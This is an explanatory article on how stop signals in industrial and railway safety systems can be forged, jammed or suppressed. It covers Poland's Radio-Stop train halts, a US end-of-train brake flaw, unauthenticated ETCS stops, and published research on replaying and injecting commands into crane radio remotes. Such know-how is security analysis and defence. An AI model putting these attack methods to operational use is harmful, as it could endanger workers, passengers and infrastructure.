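# Forged, jammed and spoofed stop signals in industrial safety and control systems

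## What is a stop signal, and how can it be attacked?

A stop signal is a message, or a change in an electrical circuit, that halts a machine or an industrial process. It can come from a person, such as a worker who hits a red button beside a conveyor, or from an instrument that detects too much pressure, heat or current. Factories, railways, power grids and chemical plants depend on these signals, and engineers have long designed them to withstand worn contacts, cut wires and electrical noise. However, a precaution against noise may do nothing against someone who deliberately fakes or blocks a stop signal.

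### From a button to a motor

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers to halt a machine at once. ISO's international standard on the subject, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that it override everything else the machine is doing. Designers must also ensure that nobody has to consider the effects before pressing it. In practice, anyone within reach can stop the machine without entering a password or giving a reason.

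Siemens' *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) shows the parts between the stop button and a single motor. The button contains two separate electrical contacts, and current flows through both while the machine runs. Pressing the button opens them. A safety relay, a small device that monitors the contacts, then cuts the current to two contactors. These are heavy electromagnetic switches, placed one after the other in the motor's supply line, and each stays closed only while current flows through its coil. Both open, and the motor loses power. If one has welded shut, the other still breaks the line. The relay detects the fault at the next restart, because it blocks the start button until both contactors have opened and both button contacts have closed again.

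Siemens estimates the chance of a dangerous failure at about three in a hundred million per hour. That puts the circuit at the third of four safety integrity levels, the industry's grades for how rarely a safety function may fail. The estimate covers faults in the button, the relay and the contactors, and assumes that somebody tests the button once a week. It does not cover sabotage, but that matters little for this circuit, because it requires no programming and a saboteur would have to reach the wires. Replacing the wires with a radio or a network removes that protection.

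Siemens' motor loses its power immediately, which engineers call a category 0 stop. It then coasts to rest without braking, as Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for motor drives, describes. For a fast robot arm, braking under power can be better. In a category 1 stop, the controls keep the power on, use it to slow the machine, and cut it once the machine stands still. In ABB's manual for one of its robot controllers, the section *Protective stop and emergency stop* gives the delay before the power is cut as about one second. The drawback is that the stop depends on powered electronics working correctly during that second.

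### From a pressure sensor to a valve

A chemical plant cannot rely on someone noticing trouble in time. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator typically fails to take the right action one time in ten. Plants therefore install safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) lists the standard parts of such a system as sensors, a logic solver, and "final elements", the valves or switches that carry out the shutdown.

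In a vessel whose pressure must stay below a fixed limit, a sensor turns the pressure into an electric current, commonly 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top. Because the lowest genuine reading is 4, a current of zero means a broken wire, not an empty vessel. A safety controller, the specially certified computer that does the work of Honeywell's logic solver, receives the current and compares the reading with the limit. Some plants fit three sensors and shut down when any two read too high, so that one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

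Once the pressure passes the limit, the controller cuts the current to a small pilot valve, which releases the compressed air holding a much larger valve open against a spring. The spring closes the large valve, and nothing more flows into the vessel. The trip should then stay in force until a person resets it; HSE accepts a self-resetting trip only with a specific justification.

A safe state is the condition a system goes to when it stops or detects a fault, such as a closed valve or a motor without power. In both chains, the stop works by removing current in one and air pressure in the other. Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, calls the wiring version of this fail-safe approach the closed-circuit principle. A cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect as a genuine order to stop, so the most common breakdowns leave the equipment harmless.

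Cutting the power does not make every process or machine safe. A chemical reaction that produces its own heat may need cooling, stirring or an injected inhibitor to stay under control, and HSE treats the loss of any one of these as a possible danger in itself. ISO notes that even on ordinary machines, a magnetic chuck that grips a workpiece may have to stay powered during an emergency stop.

### Stopping without cause and failing to stop

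A stop channel is the whole path from the decision to stop to the thing that halts, including the people along it. It can fail by stopping without cause or by not stopping when it should. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* classifies faults that could lead to needless trips as "safe" failures and faults that may keep the system from acting when required as "dangerous" ones. Calling needless trips "safe" fits the assumption that a halted plant hurts nobody.

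That assumption does not always hold. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator to illustrate both errors, failing to stop when necessary and stopping without cause. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can also injure people riding the escalator.

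Attackers can cause either error deliberately. A forged stop is a stop order that takes effect even though nobody with the authority to give it did. A suppressed stop is a genuine stop that an attack blocks, or one that should have happened but never does.

Whether an attacker blocks a needed stop or forces a needless one can depend more on the machine's design than on the attack. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the international standard for wireless machine controls, distinguishes an active stop, in which the operator's handset sends a stop message, from a passive stop, which happens when valid messages cease to arrive. A passive stop needs a heartbeat, a regular "all is well" message from the handset. If someone jams the radio with interference so that no messages get through, a machine that relies only on active stops will keep running even when the operator orders it to stop. The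 same jamming forces a needless stop on a machine with a heartbeat, because the heartbeat no longer arrives. Safety engineers much prefer the needless stop. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will require remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a set time.

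### Five points of attack

An attacker can go after the order, the link, the sensor, the stop logic or the reset.

The order is the command to stop. Someone who can issue it in the expected form doesn't need to break anything. In 2023, people halted trains in Poland this way by transmitting the railway's own radio stop signal. The link is whatever carries the order, such as a wire, a radio channel or a network. An attacker may insert, alter, delay or jam messages on the link.

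False sensor readings work differently, because every message can arrive intact and every controller can work as designed. A falsely high reading shuts down a safe plant, and a falsely normal one leaves a plant running towards an accident. Voting among sensors protects less against attacks than against breakdowns. If three sensors each err one time in a hundred, independently, at least two err together only about three times in ten thousand. An attacker who reaches all three through one shared network or maintenance tool can make them err together every time.

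The stop logic is the circuit, program or settings that turn an order or a reading into action. Someone who raises the trip limit or leaves a maintenance override on can suppress later stops without touching a sensor. The Triton malware targeted this logic in a petrochemical plant's safety controllers. HSE guidance written when parts of the main functional-safety standard were still drafts already warned that remote diagnostic connections could affect safety functions by changing software or settings.

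The last step is the reset. Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop must hold until a person deliberately releases it, and the release must not start the machine. An attacker who can fake both the release and the start command could set a machine moving while a technician is reaching into it. Blocking the reset has a milder effect, but it can turn a one-minute halt into a long outage.

### Checksums, secret codes and old messages

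Several of these attacks depend on the receiver being unable to tell a genuine message from a fake. Engineers add two kinds of check to messages that are easy to confuse with each other.

A parent might send a school the note "Please let Anna leave at noon" and write the number of letters at the bottom. If rain washes out a word, the count no longer matches and the school telephones home. The number is a checksum, which is extra information that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. A checksum can reveal accidental damage but does not prevent forgery, because Anna could write her own note and count its letters.

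If the parent and the school agree on a secret number, the parent can calculate the figure at the bottom from that number and every letter of the note. This figure is called a message authentication code. Even if Anna knows the method, she can't work out the right figure for her own note without the secret number.

IEC's definition of a "valid signal" for wireless controls stays on the checksum side. A message is valid if it passes the receiver's error check and carries the receiver's address, and neither requires a secret. The error check has to be a good one. One way to meet the standard is to show that, when interference flips one bit in a thousand, the chance of a corrupted message getting through unnoticed is below one in a hundred million. But that figure describes noise. A forger who knows the public rule computes the correct check bits and gets through every time. Against a 32-bit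 authentication code, someone without the key has about one chance in four billion with each guess. (IEC also provides for a key switch or an access code on the handset where a machine needs protection from unauthorised use. That keeps a stranger from using the handset, but it does not by itself keep out a stranger with another transmitter.)

Even a perfect authentication code does not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. If Anna keeps Monday's note and hands it in again on Thursday, the figure at the bottom is still correct, because neither the words nor the secret has changed. The attacker needs neither the key nor any understanding of the message. An attacker can forge a stop by replaying a recorded stop order, or suppress one by replaying a recorded heartbeat, so that the machine keeps receiving "all is well" after the real handset has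 stopped transmitting.

To prevent replay, the sender can include something that changes, such as the date, a running number or a random number that the receiver has just sent out, and calculate the code over that as well. The receiver then rejects any out-of-date message. In a safety system, however, a clock that has drifted or a counter that lost its place in a power cut can make the receiver reject a genuine stop, which on most machines is worse than accepting a false one. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring a valid, current code for heartbeats and restarts, but letting any doubtful message halt the machine. An attacker can then still forge a stop easily, but cannot forge the messages that keep the machine running. No code helps against jamming, because the message never arrives.

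### What an attacker gains

A forged stop can do damage without any further attack. It can idle a production line or strand a trainload of passengers, and restarting a large process can take far longer than shutting it down. That is enough for an extortionist, or for a government that wants to disrupt another country without killing anyone. Repeated false stops also wear down operators' trust, and they may switch on an override, which blocks real stops too.

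Suppressing a stop does no harm until a dangerous condition arises, so an attacker who wants an explosion or an injury has to disable the protection and then either cause that condition or wait for one. This takes more work than forging a stop, but it can do much more harm. Unlike a forged stop, which is obvious within seconds, a disabled trip can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or needs it.

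## How did forged radio signals stop trains?

Poland's railway records around five hundred forged stops a year. It decided to introduce a signal that could stop trains by radio after a collision near the village of Otłoczyn in August 1980. A freight train had set off without permission onto a line where a passenger train was coming the other way. The dispatchers realized the trains were about to collide but had no means of stopping either one, and 67 people died.

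### A stop open to anyone in range

The signal, called Radio-Stop, is a short sequence of audible tones on the railway's radio channels. When the equipment in a locomotive receives it, the train brakes. The tones don't identify a train or a sender. A dispatcher who sees two trains heading for each other can therefore stop everything in range without first working out which trains those are or who operates them.

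Anybody else with a suitable transmitter can send the stop signal, because the system neither encrypts the tones nor checks who sent them. Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said that the equipment costs as little as $30 and that people had described the signal on Polish radio and railway forums for years.

Late on 25 August 2023, someone began transmitting the signal repeatedly around Szczecin, in north-west Poland. Between transmissions, railway radios played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. More than 20 trains stopped at about half past eleven, and traffic did not resume until about two in the morning, according to the Ukrainian transport portal CFTS. On 27 August, more signals stopped four passenger trains and three freight trains on a line in the north-east. Police arrested two men, aged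 24 and 29, in a flat in Białystok the same day. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that one was a police officer. Prosecutors charged both men with offences that carry up to eight years in prison. On 29 August, two days after the arrests, forged signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters.

Officials and commentators disagreed about what had happened. Paweł Szefernaker, a deputy interior minister, saw an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity site, called the incidents pranks and objected to the word "cyberattack", since nobody had hacked into anything. Stanisław Żaryn, the spokesman for the security services, said that Russia had an interest in destabilising Poland, but that this was not enough to conclude that it had caused the incidents. His caution seems right, because the method did not require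 a state's resources and the anthem is weak evidence of who sent the signals.

### Hundreds of false stops a year

Forged stops were already common, which gives the prank theory some support. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish railway magazine *Z Biegiem Szyn*, gives the rail regulator's yearly counts of unauthorised signals: 541 in 2018, 709 in 2019, 537 in 2020, 557 in 2021 and 482 in 2022. The regulator classes them as hooliganism, along with stone-throwing and obstacles on the track, but its report for 2018 also mentioned thieves who used such signals to stop trains and steal fuel and crushed stone.

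Few senders get caught. Poland's rail accident investigators counted 706 uses of the signal in 2021, including genuine ones, and in 460 of those cases nobody could identify the sender. The sender may be anywhere in range and can leave before a search begins.

The same article cites a 2018 report by NIK, the state audit office, which found that Radio-Stop prevented 58 accidents from the start of 2012 to the middle of 2017. Over the same period, the track operator, PKP PLK, logged 1,873 unauthorised stop signals, or about 32 for every accident prevented. The auditors said that the misuse grew every year and that the operator did little except record the cases and look for the culprits, mostly without success.

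According to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, NIK later examined disruption from unauthorised radio-stop signals in 2020 to 2023 as part of a wider audit of railway crisis management. NIK found in *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024) that the minister responsible for transport had failed to ensure that crisis management on the railways worked. The ministry's crisis plan covered risks to road transport but left out comparable risks to rail. The auditors rated the railway companies' own procedures more highly. Their criticism concerned planning, and better plans would not have made the tones harder to imitate.

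### A checksum at the end of the train

North American freight trains use radio differently, to link a device on the last car with a unit in the locomotive. The device sends information to the locomotive, which has allowed railroads to do without the caboose, the crewed car that used to run at the back. The driver can also signal the device to apply the brakes, which is useful on a very long train. The brakes come on when air escapes from a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe empties faster if it opens at both ends.

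Unlike the Polish tones, these messages carry a checksum, but a forger can compute it too. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a warning about this weakness, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) states that all versions of the protocol are affected and that an attacker could send brake commands to the rear device. The flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 for severity under version 3 of the scoring rules and 7.2 under version 4. The attacker needs no password and no mistake by the crew, which raises the score, but has to be nearby, which lowers it. CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

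The warning came long after the flaw was first reported. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* tells this history largely from the account of Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits. Smith found the flaw in 2012 and worked with a predecessor of CISA for several years to persuade the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, to fix it. The association wanted proof from the real world, not just a laboratory, but such proof is hard to get because it requires interfering with a train's brakes. When the *Boston Review* published an article based on Smith's findings in 2016, the association called it inaccurate. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, discovered the flaw in 2018 and presented it at a hacker conference. Smith has since learned that somebody had already reported it to the association in 2005.

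Smith says that someone with less than $500 of hardware could control a train's brakes from a very long distance, cause derailments, or shut down the entire national railway. Chris Butera, a senior official at CISA, answered that an attacker would need access to the rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that a widespread attack would take many people across the country. The need for deep knowledge is hard to reconcile with CISA's own advisory, which rates the complexity of an attack as low. Butera is more convincing about a national shutdown, because Siemens, one of the manufacturers, confirms that the attacker has to be within radio range of the devices, so each transmitter threatens only the trains near it. Likewise, forged signals in several regions of Poland in August 2023 caused delays and much alarm, but most of the network kept running.

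For a single train, a forged command may do worse than stop it. CISA warns that an attacker could "induce brake failure" or overwhelm the brake system, but its advisory does not explain how. One plausible reason is that each use of the brakes draws on compressed air that takes time to refill, so a train that has just braked several times has less left to brake again. If so, the argument that a needless stop is harmless does not justify leaving this link open.

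The repair will be slow. Siemens plans no software fix for its existing devices because the fault lies in the shared protocol. The association is working on new equipment and protocols instead. SecurityWeek reported that about 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear devices need upgrading, and that the work should begin in 2026. Since a locomotive's unit has to work with whatever rear device its next train carries, the railroads will probably have to keep using the old protocol for some time after the first new devices arrive.

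### Stops without a code, releases with one

Europe's standard signalling system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), authenticates ordinary radio messages but deliberately leaves emergency stop messages unauthenticated. On lines that use the system's radio link, a control centre sends each train movement authorities, which are permissions to travel a certain distance at up to a certain speed. A forged movement authority could send a train onto an occupied stretch of track, so ordinary messages carry a message authentication code. The train and the control centre compute this code with new keys for each session, derived from a secret they already share. A part of ETCS called EuroRadio handles this authentication.

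*An attack against message authentication in the ERTMS train to trackside communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) describes an exception to EuroRadio's authentication check. A message that the sender marks as high priority carries no authentication code and skips the check. Only two kinds of message may be sent this way: the unconditional emergency stop, and the conditional emergency stop, which applies only if the train has not yet passed a given point. Someone without the key can therefore forge either kind of stop. They cannot forge the revocation that the control centre must send to cancel it, because revocations have to pass the full check.

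This vulnerability is harder to exploit than the Polish one. A train accepts an unauthenticated stop only after it has set up an authenticated session with the control centre, so an attacker has to insert a message into an existing connection and can't simply broadcast on the right channel. GSM-R, the digital radio network that carries the messages, also encrypts them, but it is a railway version of an old mobile phone standard and has inherited its weaknesses. For instance, when a train's radio connects to a base station, only the radio has to prove its identity. An earlier formal analysis of the protocol, which Chothia and colleagues cite, counted the unauthenticated stop as a flaw.

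Forging permission to move is far harder than forging a command to stop. Chothia and colleagues found a weakness in EuroRadio's authentication code and used it to forge a movement authority from messages they had generated themselves. On a real railway, the attack depends on a rare coincidence between two codes, which an attacker who only wants to stop a train does not need. The team estimated that an attacker would have to listen in on every control centre in a country as large as the United Kingdom for a month and a half to have a 1% chance of controlling a train.

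Chothia and colleagues report the rule but not the designers' reasons for it. Reliability is probably a better explanation than speed, since computing the code takes a tiny fraction of a second. A genuine stop signal can fail a check because somebody loaded the wrong key or because two clocks disagree, and such faults can appear in many places at once. In March 2022 a supplier's software update caused Polish signalling computers to encode the date wrongly. According to NIK, this disrupted 13 of the track operator's 23 regional divisions, and the railway cancelled 457 trains and delayed 1,328 more. If Radio-Stop had depended on a correct date from the same computers, it could have failed across much of the country on the same day.

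EuroRadio waives the check for stops but requires it for revocations, so an error in either case is likely to leave the train standing still. If a train wrongly rejects a revocation, it stays where it is until somebody resolves the problem, whereas wrongly accepting one may send it towards the danger that prompted the stop.

Sharing keys would also be difficult in the Polish system, which is the best argument for leaving its stop signal open to all in range. The person who first sees the danger may be a dispatcher or a driver, and the trains that have to stop may belong to several companies. All their radios would need the same secret code, and one stolen radio could then reveal it. A newly arrived locomotive might also lack the current key and fail to respond to a stop signal that the trains around it obey. This argument doesn't apply to ETCS, where each train already shares a secret with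 the control centre, so only reliability can justify exempting stop messages from authentication there.

### What does a false stop cost?

All of this assumes that false stops cause little disruption. Ireneusz Merchel, then the head of PKP PLK, told Radio Kraków that the dispatcher and the driver check by radio whether a signal was genuine, and if it was not, the trains move on within a few minutes. That is a fair description of a single false signal, but on the night in Szczecin the signal kept coming and trains stood for about two and a half hours. The routine also teaches staff to question genuine stop signals.

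The danger also depends on where a train stops. In April 2025 Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) caught a 57-year-old man in Wrocław who had been using Radio-Stop to halt trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. ABW (2025) said that this had created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. Prosecutors and security agencies have reasons to stress the danger, and the operator has reasons to play it down, but railway engineers have also raised concerns about stopping trains on bridges. When experts wrote the specifications for GSM-R, they considered automatic braking of all trains in an area but rejected it, partly because it can create dangers of its own on bridges and viaducts and in tunnels, where passengers can't easily get out and rescuers can't easily get in.

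An attacker has to be within radio range, which limits the harm by ruling out attacks from another continent and narrowing the police search. Even so, the man in Wrocław went on for over a year before several agencies working together caught him. Perfect authentication of the radio would not have ended the misuse of emergency brakes either. In February 2026 a 25-year-old man pulled the emergency brakes on a train carrying oil to Ukraine. Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026) reports that psychiatrists judged him to have been insane at the time, while the security agency is still checking whether someone put him up to it. But someone pulling a brake handle has to be on the train and can stop only that one, while someone sending a radio signal from a flat can stop every train in range.

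The auditors' figures allow a rough test of whether an open stop is worth its price. Suppose that a secret code had blocked all 1,873 false signals between 2012 and mid-2017, but had also caused trains to reject one genuine stop in a hundred. Of the 58 accidents that Radio-Stop prevented, the railway should then have expected 0.58 to happen after all:

58 × 0.01 = 0.58 accidents, and 1,873 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 3,200 false stops avoided per accident allowed.

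Between 2018 and 2022 the regulator counted about 565 false stops a year, so 3,200 is nearly six years' worth. Most people would accept that many to prevent one serious collision, so on these numbers the open signal is the better choice. If the code failed only once in ten thousand genuine stops, the railway would avoid about 320,000 false stops, or about 570 years' worth, for each accident it allowed. The code would then look like a much better choice than the open signal, especially if one of those false stops might cause harm on a bridge.

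The calculation is crude because it treats all accidents as equal, ignores the cost of the equipment, and assumes that codes fail one at a time, although the software update of 2022 shows how they could fail together. Even so, it shows that the case for an open channel depends on how often a check would block a genuine stop, as well as on the agreed point that a missed stop is worse than a false one. The case weakens as the check improves.

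### What replaced the tones

Another solution is to separate the alarm from the brakes, which Poland is doing by moving its railway to GSM-R. According to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), the new radio came into full use on its first lines, around Warsaw and the Gdańsk area, on 14 December 2025. More lines followed in February and March 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 kilometres. The operator says the change greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarm signals, which it calls one of the main flaws of the old radio. Developing Telecoms reported that testing on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important, was due to start in August 2026.

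The digital network's emergency call does not apply the brakes but alerts the drivers, who then have to act. Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, a presentation at Poland's Railway Institute, explains that the European specifications for GSM-R do not permit the call to be connected to the brakes. Besides the danger on bridges and in tunnels, the experts who wrote the specifications objected that automatic braking would badly disrupt traffic and that railways would have to rebuild their locomotives and get them approved again. The call also goes out through whole radio cells, and if the network repeats it in the neighbouring cells, it can cover 40 to 50 kilometres, well beyond the site of the danger. Because the call reaches so many trains, it does less harm if each driver can judge how to respond.

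A forged alarm can therefore no longer stop a train unless the driver believes it. But a genuine alarm now works only if the driver is awake, attentive and quick to react. Pawlik noted that Poland's accident investigators and many train drivers wanted to keep automatic braking for this reason, and proposed a successor, "Radiostop 2.0". It would track each train by satellite positioning, brake only those inside the danger area, and avoid stopping trains in places where a sudden stop could do harm, such as bridges and tunnels.

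A digital network can also stop trains without any attacker. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported that a digital radio failure halted rail traffic across Germany for about two hours on the evening of 23 June 2026. No forged signal in Poland has stopped trains over such a large area, because a transmitter only affects trains within its range.

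## How can outsiders command a crane by radio?

Forged radio signals in Poland could only stop trains, whereas someone who imitates a crane's remote control can also start the crane and move its load. The same handset sends all of these commands.

### From the handset to the hook

An industrial radio controller consists of a transmitter and a receiver. The operator carries the transmitter, which may be a pocket-sized remote or a box of joysticks on a belt. The receiver sits on the machine, often high up on a crane, and contains relays (electrically operated switches). When the operator presses "up", the transmitter sends a message with the code for "up". The receiver decodes it and closes the matching relay, which starts the hoist motor.

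Several cranes may work within range of one another, so each message also carries a pairing code, a number that the transmitter shares with its own receiver. The receiver ignores messages with any other number, which keeps one operator from accidentally moving another's load. The code does not stop an attacker, because it goes out with every message and usually stays the same for years. Some manufacturers print it on the case.

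The emergency stop travels over the same radio link. When a stop message arrives, the receiver opens two safety relays between the power supply and all the other relays, so the machine loses power whatever else the controller is doing. The second relay ensures that power is still cut if one sticks, as with the two contactors in Siemens' wired circuit, but it does not help verify who sent the message.

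### What Trend Micro tested

In 2016 builders were renovating the block of flats where a researcher at the security company Trend Micro lived. The researcher, who tells the story in *Radio Killed the Radio Stars*, was running a display of nearby radio signals and noticed bursts that coincided with the noise of the crane overhead. Colleagues joined the project, which grew into a study of the whole industry.

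For *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues read the technical documents of 17 manufacturers and tested 14 devices from seven of them. They bought controllers from two Taiwanese makers, Saga and Juuko, and took them apart in a laboratory, where a toy crane wired to a real industrial receiver showed the effects of their tests. They tested the other five makes on working equipment at factories, building sites and transport companies. They found places to test easily. More than a dozen building sites within ten kilometres used such remotes, and eight let them run tests.

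The team tried replay on all seven makes. Forging new commands required working out how a manufacturer's messages were built, which they did only for Saga and Juuko.

Most worryingly, in every case the researchers could switch the machine back on after the operator had pressed the emergency stop. On these controllers, a start message counts as the deliberate release that ISO's standard requires, and the receiver could not check which transmitter had sent it. An attacker could therefore restart a crane while the worker who stopped it was reaching under its load.

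### Recording a command and playing it back

Replay takes the least skill. An attacker needs only a radio that can record a command and transmit it again, which makes the machine repeat what it did before. All seven makes accepted recorded commands. Andersson and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at $100 to $2,000. Balduzzi later told the trade journalist Imogen Campion that it cost less than €100 (*Hacking cranes*, 2023).

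An attacker has to be close enough to receive the controller's signals, which the team did from a car 300 metres away. They expected better antennas and amplifiers to extend an attacker's reach to kilometres. They also tested how an attacker might choose a victim. A steel company's training video showed the controller's brand on an operator's shoulder strap, and the manufacturer's manuals supplied the technical details. They then sat in a public park across a motorway from the plant and monitored its cranes' radio traffic for hours.

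A rolling code would have stopped simple replay. The transmitter and the receiver share a secret and keep count of the messages. If the operator's last press was number 41, the receiver will next accept a code computed from the secret and the number 42, or from a slightly higher number in case the operator pressed a button while out of range. A recording of number 41 no longer works. Many car keys and garage-door remotes have used rolling codes for years, but Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* states that none of the industrial products the team inspected used them. Juuko came closest. Its messages carried a changing number, but the receiver never checked it.

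Rolling codes have weaknesses too. *RollBack* (2022) describes how thieves could set back some cars' counters by replaying several old signals from the key in a row, so that used codes work again. An earlier attack, RollJam, blocks a signal while recording it, so its code is still unused when the thief sends it. A crane should be easier to protect than a car. A car key may send nothing for days, and the car has to tolerate a gap in the count. But many crane controllers send heartbeats every few seconds while they are on, so the receiver could keep a much stricter count and reject a message that arrives even slightly late. Andersson and colleagues were surprised that Juuko did not use its heartbeats this way.

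### Writing new commands

An attacker who can only replay recorded messages has to wait for the operator to send the command the attacker wants. Command injection, the forging of new commands, removes that limit but takes more preparation, typically buying a controller of the same make for $500 to $1,500 and studying its messages. After that, the team needed to capture only one message from the target.

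The team got around both manufacturers' precautions. Saga's messages included a checksum, but for any given command it was the same on every device, so the team could copy it without working out how it was calculated. Juuko scrambled its messages so that the same button produced a different-looking message each time, but the scrambling was so weak that the team could recover the pairing code from a single message and swap one command for another without unscrambling the rest. In the laboratory, the team's script made the toy crane pick up a load, turn and set it down. The researchers also built a portable device for under $40 that could catch a message and send another in its place, such as "up" when the operator had pressed "down".

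A keyed message authentication code covering the command and the counter together would have blocked this. If a controller adds a rolling code that doesn't depend on the command, an attacker who intercepts a fresh code before it reaches the receiver can attach it to a different command. Encryption isn't a full substitute either. Juuko's scrambling was a crude form of encryption, and the team still altered messages.

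### Holding a crane at a standstill

A single forged stop halts work on a building site for a few minutes. If a hidden transmitter keeps repeating it, the crane stays idle until the transmitter's battery runs out. The attacker needs only a recording of one genuine stop. When the researchers tried to restart a machine with its own handset, the relays closed, but the next forged stop opened them again. Some controllers transmit continuously to keep their channel occupied, but a slightly stronger or closer transmitter still got the stops through.

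The attack worked on all six makes that had an emergency stop (the seventh, from Circuit Design, had none). CISA's *Hetronic Nova-M*, a warning about one of the six, says that an attacker could keep the load in a permanent "stop" state. The attack looks to the owner like a faulty controller, which makes it attractive to extortionists. They can demonstrate it, let the crane run again and then ask for money.

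Rolling codes or keyed authentication would make the receiver ignore forged stop commands, but an attacker could still stop the crane by jamming the signal. The German manufacturer HBC-radiomatic says in *Cyber security in industrial radio remote control systems* that overwhelming interference will inevitably put its machines into their safe state. Authentication therefore helps a crane owner much less with stop commands than with start and movement commands, where a forgery can drop a load on someone.

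### Taking over the pairing

Most manufacturers let customers add or replace a handset, and an attacker can abuse that feature to pair their own. On the Saga controller, once a technician had enabled the function, the receiver accepted a new transmitter for four minutes after every power-up. Pairing didn't require touching the receiver, which is useful when it is at the top of a tower. Researchers recorded a pairing, replayed it to another receiver and took control of it. They could also forge a pairing message for any Saga device.

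After the takeover, the receiver ignored everything from the original handset. Pressing the emergency stop would do nothing, so this attack suppresses stops as well as forging commands. It is significantly limited, though, because Saga shipped the controllers with the pairing function disabled, and the researchers had to switch it on themselves. CISA's official warning about this product, *GAIN Electronic Co. Ltd SAGA1-L Series*, rates forced pairing as harder to carry out than replay.

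Protected pairing would require someone at the machine to approve the new handset, for example over a short-range infrared link. The two devices would also exchange a one-time number, and each would compute the pairing code from that number and a secret installed at the factory, so the code would never be transmitted. The Juuko controller shows why both parts are necessary. Its receiver entered pairing mode only after someone opened it and pressed a button, but an attacker could skip that step by reading the pairing code from one radio message and programming it into another handset.

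### Changing the controller's program

An attacker can also reach a controller through the computer that technicians use to configure it. Saga and Juuko sold software and a cable that let customers reassign buttons or change the pairing code. Neither program required a password, and according to Telecrane's manual, its software didn't either. Malware on a technician's computer could alter any controller connected to it, without the attacker coming within radio range. Andersson and colleagues considered this the hardest of the attacks and put its cost at $5,000 to $50,000.

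The team read out Saga's firmware, the built-in program that runs the controller, and wrote changes to it. The firmware did check at every start that the memory was intact, but the check was stored in memory that an attacker could overwrite. An attacker could disable a button, or install a program that misbehaves after a certain number of presses, so the machine may behave normally for months after the tampering.

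Signed firmware addresses this. The manufacturer signs each program with a private key, and the controller installs only programs whose signature it can verify with the matching public key. The code that verifies the signature has to be in memory that no update can change, or it will fail as Saga's check did. Signing the program doesn't protect the settings, so changes to the buttons or the pairing code need their own protection, such as a technician's login.

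### Passcodes, operator tags and virtual fences

Many controllers had security features that did not stop an attacker with a different transmitter. On some, the operator had to enter a passcode or turn a key before the handset would transmit. This kept a passer-by from using the handset, but the attacker's transmitter had no such lock. The start message contained no proof that anyone had entered the passcode, so the receiver also accepted forged start messages.

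Operator tags have the same problem. HBC-radiomatic sells a card that identifies the operator to the handset and unlocks functions according to the operator's skill. The team had not tested it, but pointed out that thieves can steal or clone such cards. Even a card that nobody could clone would protect only the handset, unless the radio messages carried proof of the card to the receiver.

A virtual fence is more useful because the check takes place at the machine. Of about a dozen cranes the team examined, one had an infrared sensor pointing at the ground and accepted commands only when the handset was within the beam. An attacker would have to imitate the infrared signal too, or wait until the operator had activated the crane. For that reason, Andersson and colleagues recommended such fences as a short-term measure. But some manufacturers implement the fence with radio heartbeats, which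 add no second channel. The team forged these heartbeats on the Juuko controller, and the receiver behaved as if the operator were nearby.

### How the manufacturers responded

In January 2019 Computer Weekly's *Millions of industrial remote controllers open to attack* reported Trend Micro as saying that all the suppliers had accepted its advice, and that one had issued its first ever security update. But that May, *Hey operator, where's your crane?* (Balduzzi, Maggi and Andersson, 2019) listed only three of the seven as having released a fix.

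| Manufacturer | Devices and place of test | Attacks that worked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | 2, laboratory | All five | New firmware |
| Juuko | 1, laboratory | All five | No fix until October 2020 |
| Telecrane | 1, on site | Replay, repeated stops; reprogramming, judging by its manual | New firmware |
| Hetronic | 3, on site | Replay, repeated stops | New firmware |
| Autec | 5, on site | Replay, repeated stops | No fix; product at end of life |
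| Elca | 1, on site | Replay, repeated stops | No fix; product at end of life |
| Circuit Design | 1, on site | Replay | No fix; product built to specification |

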